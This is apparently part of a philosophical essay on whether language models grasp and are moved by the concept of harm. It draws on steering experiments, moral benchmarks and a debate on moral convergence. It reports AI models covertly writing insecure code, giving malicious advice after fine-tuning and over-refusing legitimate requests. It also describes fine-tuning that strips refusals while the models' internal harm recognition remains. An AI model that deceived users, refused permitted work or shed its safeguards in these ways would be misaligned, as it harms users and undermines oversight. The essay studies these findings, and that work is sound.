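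Zhao and colleagues examined a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it repeatedly updates for each token. They looked at the last token of the user's instruction and the last of the formatting tokens that the software adds between the instruction and the model's reply. At both points the network has processed the whole instruction, but the models refused fewer harmful requests when the researchers left out the formatting tokens. This suggested that the decision to refuse forms mostly after the instruction ends.

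For each place, Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states for harmful requests that the model refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it accepted. They could then score any other request by which average it was closer to:

score = cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)

Here h is the request's hidden state, and cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A request with a similarity of 0.7 to the harmful average and 0.5 to the harmless average scores 0.2 and falls in the harmful cluster.

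The two averages differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the model's mistakes help tell the two apart. At the end of the instruction, the harmful requests that a model wrongly accepted mostly fell in the harmful cluster, and the harmless ones that it wrongly refused fell in the harmless cluster. At the end of the formatting tokens, the hidden states instead clustered by whether the model was about to refuse, regardless of what the request asked for.

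These averages hide a lot of variation. When Zhao and colleagues used the first score to classify individual requests, it flagged 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. They note that zero may not be the best dividing line between the clusters, but many of Llama 3's and Qwen2's mistakes still look more like failures to recognise harm than indifference to it.

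The clusters show only correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also tested for causation. They subtracted the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a harmfulness direction. They then added this direction to the hidden states of harmless requests, a technique called steering, which made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them. Adding a refusal direction, calculated the same way from the later position, made it refuse up to 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on refusals.

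This doesn't show that the two directions have different functions, since both can cause refusals. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed what they call a reply inversion task. They followed a request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, with a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model that had only become more inclined to refuse would still answer "No", but one that had come to treat the request as harmful would answer "Certainly".

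| Steering on a harmless request | Ordinary request | Question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Model helps | "No" |
| Along the harmfulness direction | More refusals | Answers shift to "Certainly" |
| Along the refusal direction | More refusals | Answers mostly stay "No" |

When requests were harmful, subtracting the harmfulness direction led the model to deny that the requests could cause harm, while subtracting the refusal direction generally didn't. So in these models, something that helps produce judgments about harm is separate from something that helps produce refusals, and researchers can alter either one.

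It is less clear that the first direction represents harm. Zhao and colleagues calculated it from existing collections of harmful and ordinary requests, which may differ in other ways, such as how criminal they sound. It probably tracks more than alarming words, because requests that the models wrongly refused still tended to fall in the harmless cluster. This direction also varied with the type of risk, whereas the refusal direction was much the same for every type.

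Motivation depends on whether a model's verdicts affect its conduct, so it is not the same thing as refusal. By that standard, the steering experiment is evidence that Llama 3 is motivated, since making it treat a request as harmful made it refuse. The link between verdict and conduct is stronger in some models than in others.

Further training can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to comply with some harmful requests, the models also began to accept others that hadn't appeared in the training. Yet the models' internal harmfulness scores for these requests hardly changed. This is the closest real counterpart to Roskies's patients, since the models had learned to decline harmful requests and then largely stopped, while apparently still recognising them as harmful.

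### When training on one task changes conduct everywhere

Fine-tuning can change a model's conduct far beyond the tasks used in training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. Afterwards the models sometimes gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes this broad misconduct to fine-tuning that erodes the internal structures that keep a model aligned.

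When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, the broad misconduct didn't appear. The code had the same flaws, so the model must have been responding to something about the situation, perhaps that the assistant was deceiving a user who could get hurt. A model that generalises from this kind of deception to malicious medical advice seems to represent something the two have in common. It may be more like Eugenie, who still knows what is wicked and has come to prefer it, than like Model B, which is indifferent.

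But misconduct alone can't establish this, because a model that no longer understood what is harmful might also give dangerous advice. Researchers could show the fine-tuned model its own malicious answers, without saying where they came from, and ask whether they are harmful. If it said yes, its conduct would have changed more than its understanding. If it said no, its view of harm might have changed, or it might have lost the concept or started lying. An internal score like Zhao and colleagues' could help identify a lie if the score still worked after fine-tuning. Asking the model to describe itself would be a weaker test, since it could call itself harmful only because it had learned to talk like a villain.

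### A borrowed label or the ordinary concept

An internalist can accept everything Zhao and colleagues found and say that the fine-tuned models only know what people call harmful. People labelled the requests used to compute the harmfulness direction, and human ratings shaped the models' training. On this reading, the models resemble Levy's prisoners, who may have been good at predicting other people's verdicts. An externalist will say that the models have the ordinary concept of harm but have lost the motive that used to go with it.

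Internalists don't need to win this argument, because "harmful" is much less closely tied to motivation than "wrong" is. To challenge internalism directly, researchers would have to repeat the reply inversion task with a question like "Would it be wrong for you to answer this?" If a model answered yes and this made no difference to what it did, internalists would have to explain why.

Researchers could also test whether a model's label only repeats what people call harmful. In the case of the solvent that raters wrongly mark harmless, they could look at the model's internal harmfulness score as well as its answers. If the score follows the reported injuries, it isn't simply a record of the raters' judgments. If it follows those judgments even when the model has good evidence that they are wrong, the internalist's reading would be much more plausible. Researchers could also ask the model whether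 an act is harmful and whether most people would call it harmful, and look for an intervention that changes one answer but not the other. This would parallel asking online workers for their own standards and for society's.

Leary's patients might still feel weakly motivated to do what they think they ought to do, even if other motives outweigh this one. The same might be true of a model that complies with harmful requests. To test this, researchers could train a model to comply, then steer it along the harmfulness direction and look for any effect on its conduct, such as a few more refusals or an added warning. If they found one, an internalist could say that the model was still slightly motivated to avoid harm. If steering changed only what the model said about harm and never what it did, that would be strong evidence that the model classified requests as harmful without being motivated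 to avoid harm.

Some internalists would still insist that a state that doesn't motivate can't count as a judgement. If they define "judgement" that way, they face Roskies's dilemma, because their claim then yields no predictions about patients or models. The definition also wouldn't show that an unmotivated speaker means something different by "harmful". If the meaning were different, we'd expect the speaker to apply the word to different things or reason with it differently. The existing evidence mostly suggests that people and models can lose much of their motivation without either change. That supports the externalist's view of "harmful", but it leaves open whether anyone can sincerely judge an action wrong without being motivated at all.

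### Knowing what is harmful and still doing it

A model can therefore share its developers' meaning of "harmful" and still be unsafe. Its judgment that something is harmful may not affect what it does, as with Model B, or may affect it too little to outweigh an aim such as pleasing the user. A model with malicious aims would have more use for the concept than a harmless one, because it would need to understand damage well to choose, for example, the security flaw that would do the most damage.

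A model can also be motivated to avoid harm but fail to recognise it, as physicians did when they bled their patients. If it misses the danger in a new chemical, training it to care more about avoiding harm wouldn't help until someone corrected its mistake. If it recognises the danger and answers anyway, further explanation of what "harmful" means wouldn't help. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that developers may need to deal with both problems, since the models wrongly accepted some requests that they represented internally as harmful and others that they didn't.

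Conversely, a model can behave safely without meaning the same thing by "harm" as its developers. For example, it can follow a narrow rule against helping to build bombs without understanding why bombs are harmful. Such a rule works well for the cases its writers thought of but gives no guidance on dangers they didn't foresee. An understanding of harm, together with a tendency to act on it, would be most useful with such dangers.

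If a model recognises harm but doesn't act on it, a separate safeguard sometimes can. Zhao and colleagues propose using the model's internal harmfulness score to flag a request before the model starts to answer. This doesn't give the model a motive, and it fails whenever the model misses the harm. But it uses the model's understanding of harm, which in their tests mostly survived training that had undone the model's refusals.

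## How closely models' use of moral words matches people's

To test whether models recognise harmful requests, Zhao and colleagues needed requests that people had already labelled harmful or harmless. People who label such material often disagree, so there may be no single standard for a model to match.

### Whether people agree on what is harmful

*DICES Dataset* (2023) presents more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations with AI systems, or almost 1,900 per conversation. The raters came from large and varied groups so researchers could study how people's backgrounds affect what they consider safe.

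Suppose 70 of 100 raters call a conversation unsafe and 30 call it safe. A model that answers "unsafe" disagrees with 30 raters, and no other answer would do better. If a dataset kept only the majority verdict, this model would get a perfect score, and nobody would see that 30 raters disagreed with it.

It's hard to know what those 30 had in mind. Some may have misread the conversation, while others may sincerely think that a grim joke is harmless. *DICES Dataset* acknowledges that researchers still need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from noise. The distinction matters under the matching model, because a rater who makes a mistake doesn't thereby have a different concept of harm. So we can't infer how many concepts of harm the raters have from how much they disagree.

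Writing standards down may not solve this problem. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared how twelve leading models responded to over 300,000 generated scenarios in which a model has to put one value ahead of another. In the scenarios where the models disagreed most, they broke the written specifications 5 to 13 times as often as in other scenarios.

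Some connection of this kind is expected, because if a specification permits only one answer and three models give three different answers, at least two of them must violate it. But the researchers also found faults in the specifications themselves, including principles that contradict each other and passages with more than one reasonable reading. For instance, a specification might require a model both to respect people's choices and to protect them from harm, but not specify which matters more when someone asks about climbing without ropes. Two developers who both approve of that specification could still disagree about how the model should respond.

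The matching model requires developers to share a single concept of harm, and a written specification doesn't guarantee that they do. On the connectedness model, developers who disagree may just be interpreting a shared concept differently. A coordination theorist would ask whether they can settle their disagreement. The study recommends that developers look for scenarios where models' responses differ and use them to clarify the specification.

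### Telling a good deed from a good sentence

Priya and Tom disagreed about whether frightening a patient was harmful, but neither would have called the reply harmful for containing a spelling mistake. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models distinguish between moral, grammatical and economic value. They wrote 68 sentences describing acts that ranged from terrible to admirable, with varying numbers of grammatical errors. People rated the sentences for morality or for grammar, and models rated them for both.

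People's moral and grammatical ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.58 for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open one. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about someone abandoning their children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about someone spending their retirement savings on clean water for villages.

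| Model | Its grammar ratings and people's grammar ratings | Its grammar ratings and people's moral ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.12 |

The last three models in the table and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept morality and grammar about as separate as people did. Companies have released much stronger models since then, so confusing the two may now be mainly a problem for small or old models.

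Prices produced a similar result. Qwen's estimates of the value of objects such as watches had a correlation of 0.78 with their real prices when the objects appeared by themselves. When the same objects appeared in scenes of kindness or cruelty, the correlation fell to 0.24, and the estimates followed the morality of the scene much more closely than the price.

The confusion ran in only one direction, since bad grammar and cheap watches hardly affected the models' moral ratings. Those ratings had correlations of at least 0.91 with people's. So the study gives us a reason to doubt some models' grasp of "grammatical", but not of "morally wrong". It also doesn't test the word "good" on its own, because the prompts always specified which kind of value to rate.

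On the matching model, Qwen would lack our concept of grammaticality if it kept rating wicked sentences as less grammatical after ideal reflection. Some evidence suggests it would stop. When Cho and colleagues removed the direction associated with morality from Qwen's internal activity, its grammar ratings moved closer to people's. Its price estimates also improved, with the correlation rising from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Qwen apparently had the information it needed, but moral information was interfering with it.

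Users can't make that correction themselves, because they can't change a model's internals, so it isn't the sort a coordination theorist has in mind. Ordinary explanation seems to have worked less well. The prompt had already told the models to consider the number of grammatical errors, but the moral content still affected Qwen's answers. A better test would be to tell Qwen that a sentence about a crime can be perfectly grammatical, then see whether it rates new sentences correctly.

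### Noticing what matters in a case

A model could distinguish moral value from other kinds of value and still overlook what is morally important. Kilov and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write moral analyses of short cases. Nearly 600 people compared pairs of analyses, some written by models and some by people, and chose the one they thought was better.

The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. Such cases make the morally relevant features easy to identify, because their writers leave out irrelevant details and choose words like "steal". For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant ones.

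They estimated a score, β, for how well each model did against the human analyses. If people's answers count as zero, the probability that a judge prefers the model's answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

In the first experiment, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying the morally relevant features, which means judges would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. Claude scored 0.14, which corresponds to about 53%. In the second experiment, no model did significantly better than people at this task, and three did significantly worse. Claude's score fell to −0.35, or about 41%.

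The drop is noticeable, but it would be risky to conclude much from only twelve cases. The two sets also differed in several ways, so the irrelevant details may not have caused the drop. The human standard was demanding too, since the researchers had picked the best of several human answers to each case.

The judges' ratings are also open to some doubt. They rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than other people's, so either philosophers have no advantage or the judges couldn't recognise it. In both experiments, over 72% of the judges on average sided with the majority about which answer was better. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because if eight people each tossed a coin, the larger group would contain about 64% of them on average.

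Lazar, who worked on both experiments, now thinks current models do much better than many people believe. In a follow-up, he and his colleagues generated more than 4,000 cases and kept 1,000. They asked models to identify the morally relevant features of each case, then asked again after adding irrelevant details, a surrounding chat transcript or other distractions. The models picked out much the same features both times.

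This seems to answer the worry about irrelevant details, but it compares each model with itself. A model that consistently overlooked consent would also pick out the same features both times. Lazar accepts that the test might be too easy, although it was hard enough to confuse a very small model.

Lazar also disputes the results of MoReBench, a test for which philosophers wrote detailed criteria for analysing 1,000 moral cases. The best models' analyses met only about 60–70% of the criteria, weighted by importance. Lazar and Menghang Zhu pointed out that the models were given a different task from the philosophers, who wrote criteria rather than analyses. When they gave models the philosophers' task, the score rose as high as 89%. They also found that some of the philosophers' criteria were ambiguous, and that models scored better without the ambiguities.

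MINT, Lazar's own laboratory, interprets MoReBench more pessimistically in its literature review. Models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. MINT concludes that models have learned to produce inoffensive answers without the reasoning that would support them. Ambiguous criteria might explain part of the gap between the two scores, but probably not all of it.

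In their 2026 *Nature* roadmap for evaluating moral competence, Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling competence from imitation the facsimile problem. May's surprise party example suggests testing for competence by changing one detail of a case at a time and seeing whether the model's verdict changes only when the detail matters. A single well-written answer can't show competence, because the model might have read a similar answer in its training text.

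In *Incoherent Values?*, Lazar and his colleagues tested something similar with lists of seven statements, each better than the one before. A list might run from rescuing one person to rescuing a thousand. The researchers counted how often a model preferred each statement to the same alternative, such as funding a museum. If the model cares consistently about rescuing people, that count should never fall as more people are rescued. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model that had only been through pretraining.

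Incoherence of this kind is a problem for the matching model because, if a language model's choices don't fit a stable pattern, it's unclear what criterion we should compare with people's. People's criteria are unclear for the same reason, since their values are rarely fully coherent. The connectedness model only requires a speaker to treat an inconsistency as a reason to think again, as Model C does when a user mentions motorcycles.

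Overlooking a relevant feature is also different from thinking it irrelevant. In the second experiment, models did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions, though some were worse at finding the relevant features. If a model missed that a patient hadn't consented but revised its verdict when someone pointed this out, all three views could treat the original verdict as a mistake.

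### Disagreeing with the average American

Some differences between models and people look more like differences of opinion than mistakes. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models 116 short descriptions of bad or odd behaviour that a nationally representative sample of Americans had rated in an earlier study. The descriptions come from moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added in later versions. In one description, a teenager chuckles at an amputee on the subway, and in another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year.

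The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people did. But on average the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and disloyalty, disobedience and violations of sanctity more leniently. The gap seemed to grow with capability, since the larger and newer models from most companies were further from the human average.

Kirgis calls these results preliminary. The evidence for a growing gap is a plot that reduces all the ratings to two dimensions, and Kirgis had only one sample of people to compare the models with. Model size may also have a different effect in other tests. MINT reports Ahmad and Takemoto's study of 52 models, in which larger models came closer to people's preferences about whom a self-driving car should save.

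Even if the gap is real, the average American is an odd standard for competence. Earlier research found that American liberals give more weight to care and fairness than to the other moral foundations, while conservatives weigh them all more equally. So both groups differ from the average, yet nobody thinks that either has failed to learn what "wrong" means. On the matching model, they might still have different concepts if reflection wouldn't lead them to agree. On the connectedness model, they disagree about what is wrong, and the same can be said of Kirgis's language models.

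Models also disagree with each other, sometimes sharply. MINT describes a study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who gave seven models over 10,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Llama 2 blamed the person asking in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared them in 86.9%. If both percentages cover the same posts, the two models disagreed on at least 66% of them.

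This is a lot of disagreement, but it needn't be about what a word means. A magistrate who convicts almost everyone and one who acquits almost everyone can both be talking about guilt, if each would change a verdict given new evidence. The forum study doesn't show whether the models would. A coordination theorist would want to know whether Llama 2 would change its judgement if given a good excuse for the behaviour it had condemned.

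A refusal is even weaker evidence about what a model means, especially since models' refusals don't always match their judgments about which requests are harmful. Lazar and his colleagues asked models to help people get around rules, some legitimate and others unjust or absurd. OpenAI's models refused at almost the same high rate for both kinds of rule, while xAI's Grok was willing to help with most requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the two kinds. The researchers blame the developers' later training, rather than any inability to see that a rule is unjust. If they're right, a model might agree that a rule is absurd and still refuse to help anyone break it.

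### How models arrange moral categories internally

Researchers can also look inside models to see whether they organise moral concepts as people do. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied seven matched pairs of open models. One model in each pair had only been pretrained, while the other had also been trained to follow instructions.

They calculated a direction for each of the five main moral foundations, much as Zhao and colleagues did for harmfulness. They then used these directions to score Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven pretrained models, each direction helped to distinguish posts about its foundation from other posts.

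The directions were sometimes only a little better than guessing at identifying relevant posts. They all ranked a relevant post above an irrelevant one more than 55% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Still, Yu and colleagues found that steering a model along the direction for a foundation made it give that foundation more weight in a questionnaire, and steering the other way made it give less. The effect was regular in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation.

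These results suggest that models pick up some of people's moral distinctions from ordinary text, before developers teach them any policy. Later training changed the distinctions but didn't create them. For example, it made care stand out more in one Llama model and weakened all five distinctions in a small Qwen model. This fits the connectedness view, which holds that a model's understanding can overlap with a whole community's. But the results don't establish that models and people share criteria for using moral words, because two people can both distinguish loyalty from fairness and still disagree about which acts are disloyal.

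Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about 23 open models. They started from prototype theory, which holds that people organise a concept around its most typical examples. Murder, for instance, is a more typical case of harm than a slap. Using 251,334 human judgements of everyday actions, they sorted actions into ten categories, such as care and harm, and averaged a model's internal states for the most typical actions in each category.

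In 18 of the 23 models, the averages for care and harm pointed in broadly similar directions, though they should point in opposite directions if a model treated the two as opposites. Li and colleagues also checked whether actions that people consider more typical of a category were closer to its average. Even in each model's best layer, the correlation averaged only 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55.

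Li and colleagues' conclusion from the first result, that most models fail to separate care from harm, seems too strong. Care and harm have a lot in common, since stories about both tend to involve injuries, illness and people in need. Even so, the two directions were about 70 degrees apart on average, which is more than enough for a model to tell care from harm. Yu and colleagues' findings are also compatible with this, because a model can distinguish the whole topic of hurting and helping from loyalty without representing hurting and helping as opposites.

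The result about typical examples is harder to explain away, but it may be partly due to the human judgements. Each came from a single annotator, and people disagree about how bad a slap is. Unless we know how well one annotator's judgements predict another's, we can't tell how far 0.37 falls short of what a person would achieve.

Li and colleagues then trained four models on the same judgements with direct preference optimisation, a standard method for making preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The models soon gave the right verdict on 69–78% of new cases, but their internal categories hardly changed. If a speaker's criterion consists partly of typical examples, as the matching model allows, the models may have learned people's verdicts without learning their criterion. A matching theorist who cares only about verdicts on possible cases would be less worried, but the models'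 verdicts don't fully match people's either, since they got about a quarter of new cases wrong.

The models' verdicts responded to training, which is encouraging on the coordination view. But after that training, all four models did worse on a Chinese-language test of harmlessness. Coordination isn't very stable if a correction in English doesn't carry over to Chinese, or makes things worse there. Li and colleagues also tried changing the internal categories directly. This improved the models' verdicts less, but it raised all four scores on the Chinese test, which is some evidence that resembling people internally helps a model apply what it has learned in new settings.

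### Whether different minds would converge on "good"

These mismatches might matter less if any sufficiently capable mind would end up with the same moral categories. In *Dialogue*, a written debate, the AI safety researcher Davidad argues that good is a "natural abstraction", a category that very different minds would each discover independently because it fits the world so well. Davidad compares good to integration in mathematics, which we'd expect aliens to discover and to do with mostly the same techniques as we use.

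He thinks leading models came to grasp good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In his view, the most efficient way for a model to become capable is to learn almost all human concepts and then correct them by finding more coherent explanations. A model that did this would understand good itself, not just what people think is good.

His opponent replies that no human or machine has discovered such a category. If morality were like integration, we'd expect whole classes of moral problems to have accepted solutions, but people still disagree about abortion, prisons and how to raise children. Models also give contradictory moral answers depending on how someone asks. Davidad points out that people could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. He also sees moral progress in the rule of law and in rights to life and property, although his opponent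 thinks these are too complicated and full of exceptions to count as solutions.

Davidad says he regained his confidence in the idea largely by talking to models about it. His opponent objects that people who spend a long time with a source of ideas start to think like it, and that models tend to reflect the people they talk to. That is a good reason to want evidence that doesn't come from talking to models.

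Agreement between current models would be weak evidence that other minds would agree with them, because these models learned from overlapping collections of human writing. Kirgis found that models shift towards care and fairness and away from loyalty and authority. Davidad could see this as a sign that capable models are correcting human opinion. But Kirgis also found that models from the same company tend to cluster together, which suggests that developers' training choices may explain much of the shift. More convincing evidence would come from a mind that had worked out its moral categories without human text.

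Minds with different motives would probably share some of these categories more easily than others. A poisoner, a doctor and an insurer all need to know what injures people, so each has a use for something like our concept of harm. They have less reason to agree on whether an injury still counts as harm if the victim accepted the risk. Agreeing on what is good overall seems harder still, because it depends on how much weight to give different things, and their conflicting aims lead them to different weightings.

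Davidad's view suggests a possible answer. He thinks good is fundamentally about how to behave among many agents with different aims, and every mind that has to live with others faces that problem, whatever it wants. But a common problem can have more than one solution, just as the two friends in Lewis's coordination problem could meet at either restaurant. A mind powerful enough to ignore everyone else might not need a solution.

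If Davidad is right, the matching model becomes much more plausible. Jackson and Pettit hoped that people's moral opinions would converge after enough reflection, and models' opinions might converge with them. The other two views depend less on Davidad being right, since neither requires people and models to eventually agree about everything.

Converging on the category wouldn't guarantee that models behave well either. Davidad agrees with his opponent that current models often deceive their users, and compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but makes mistakes in an exam.
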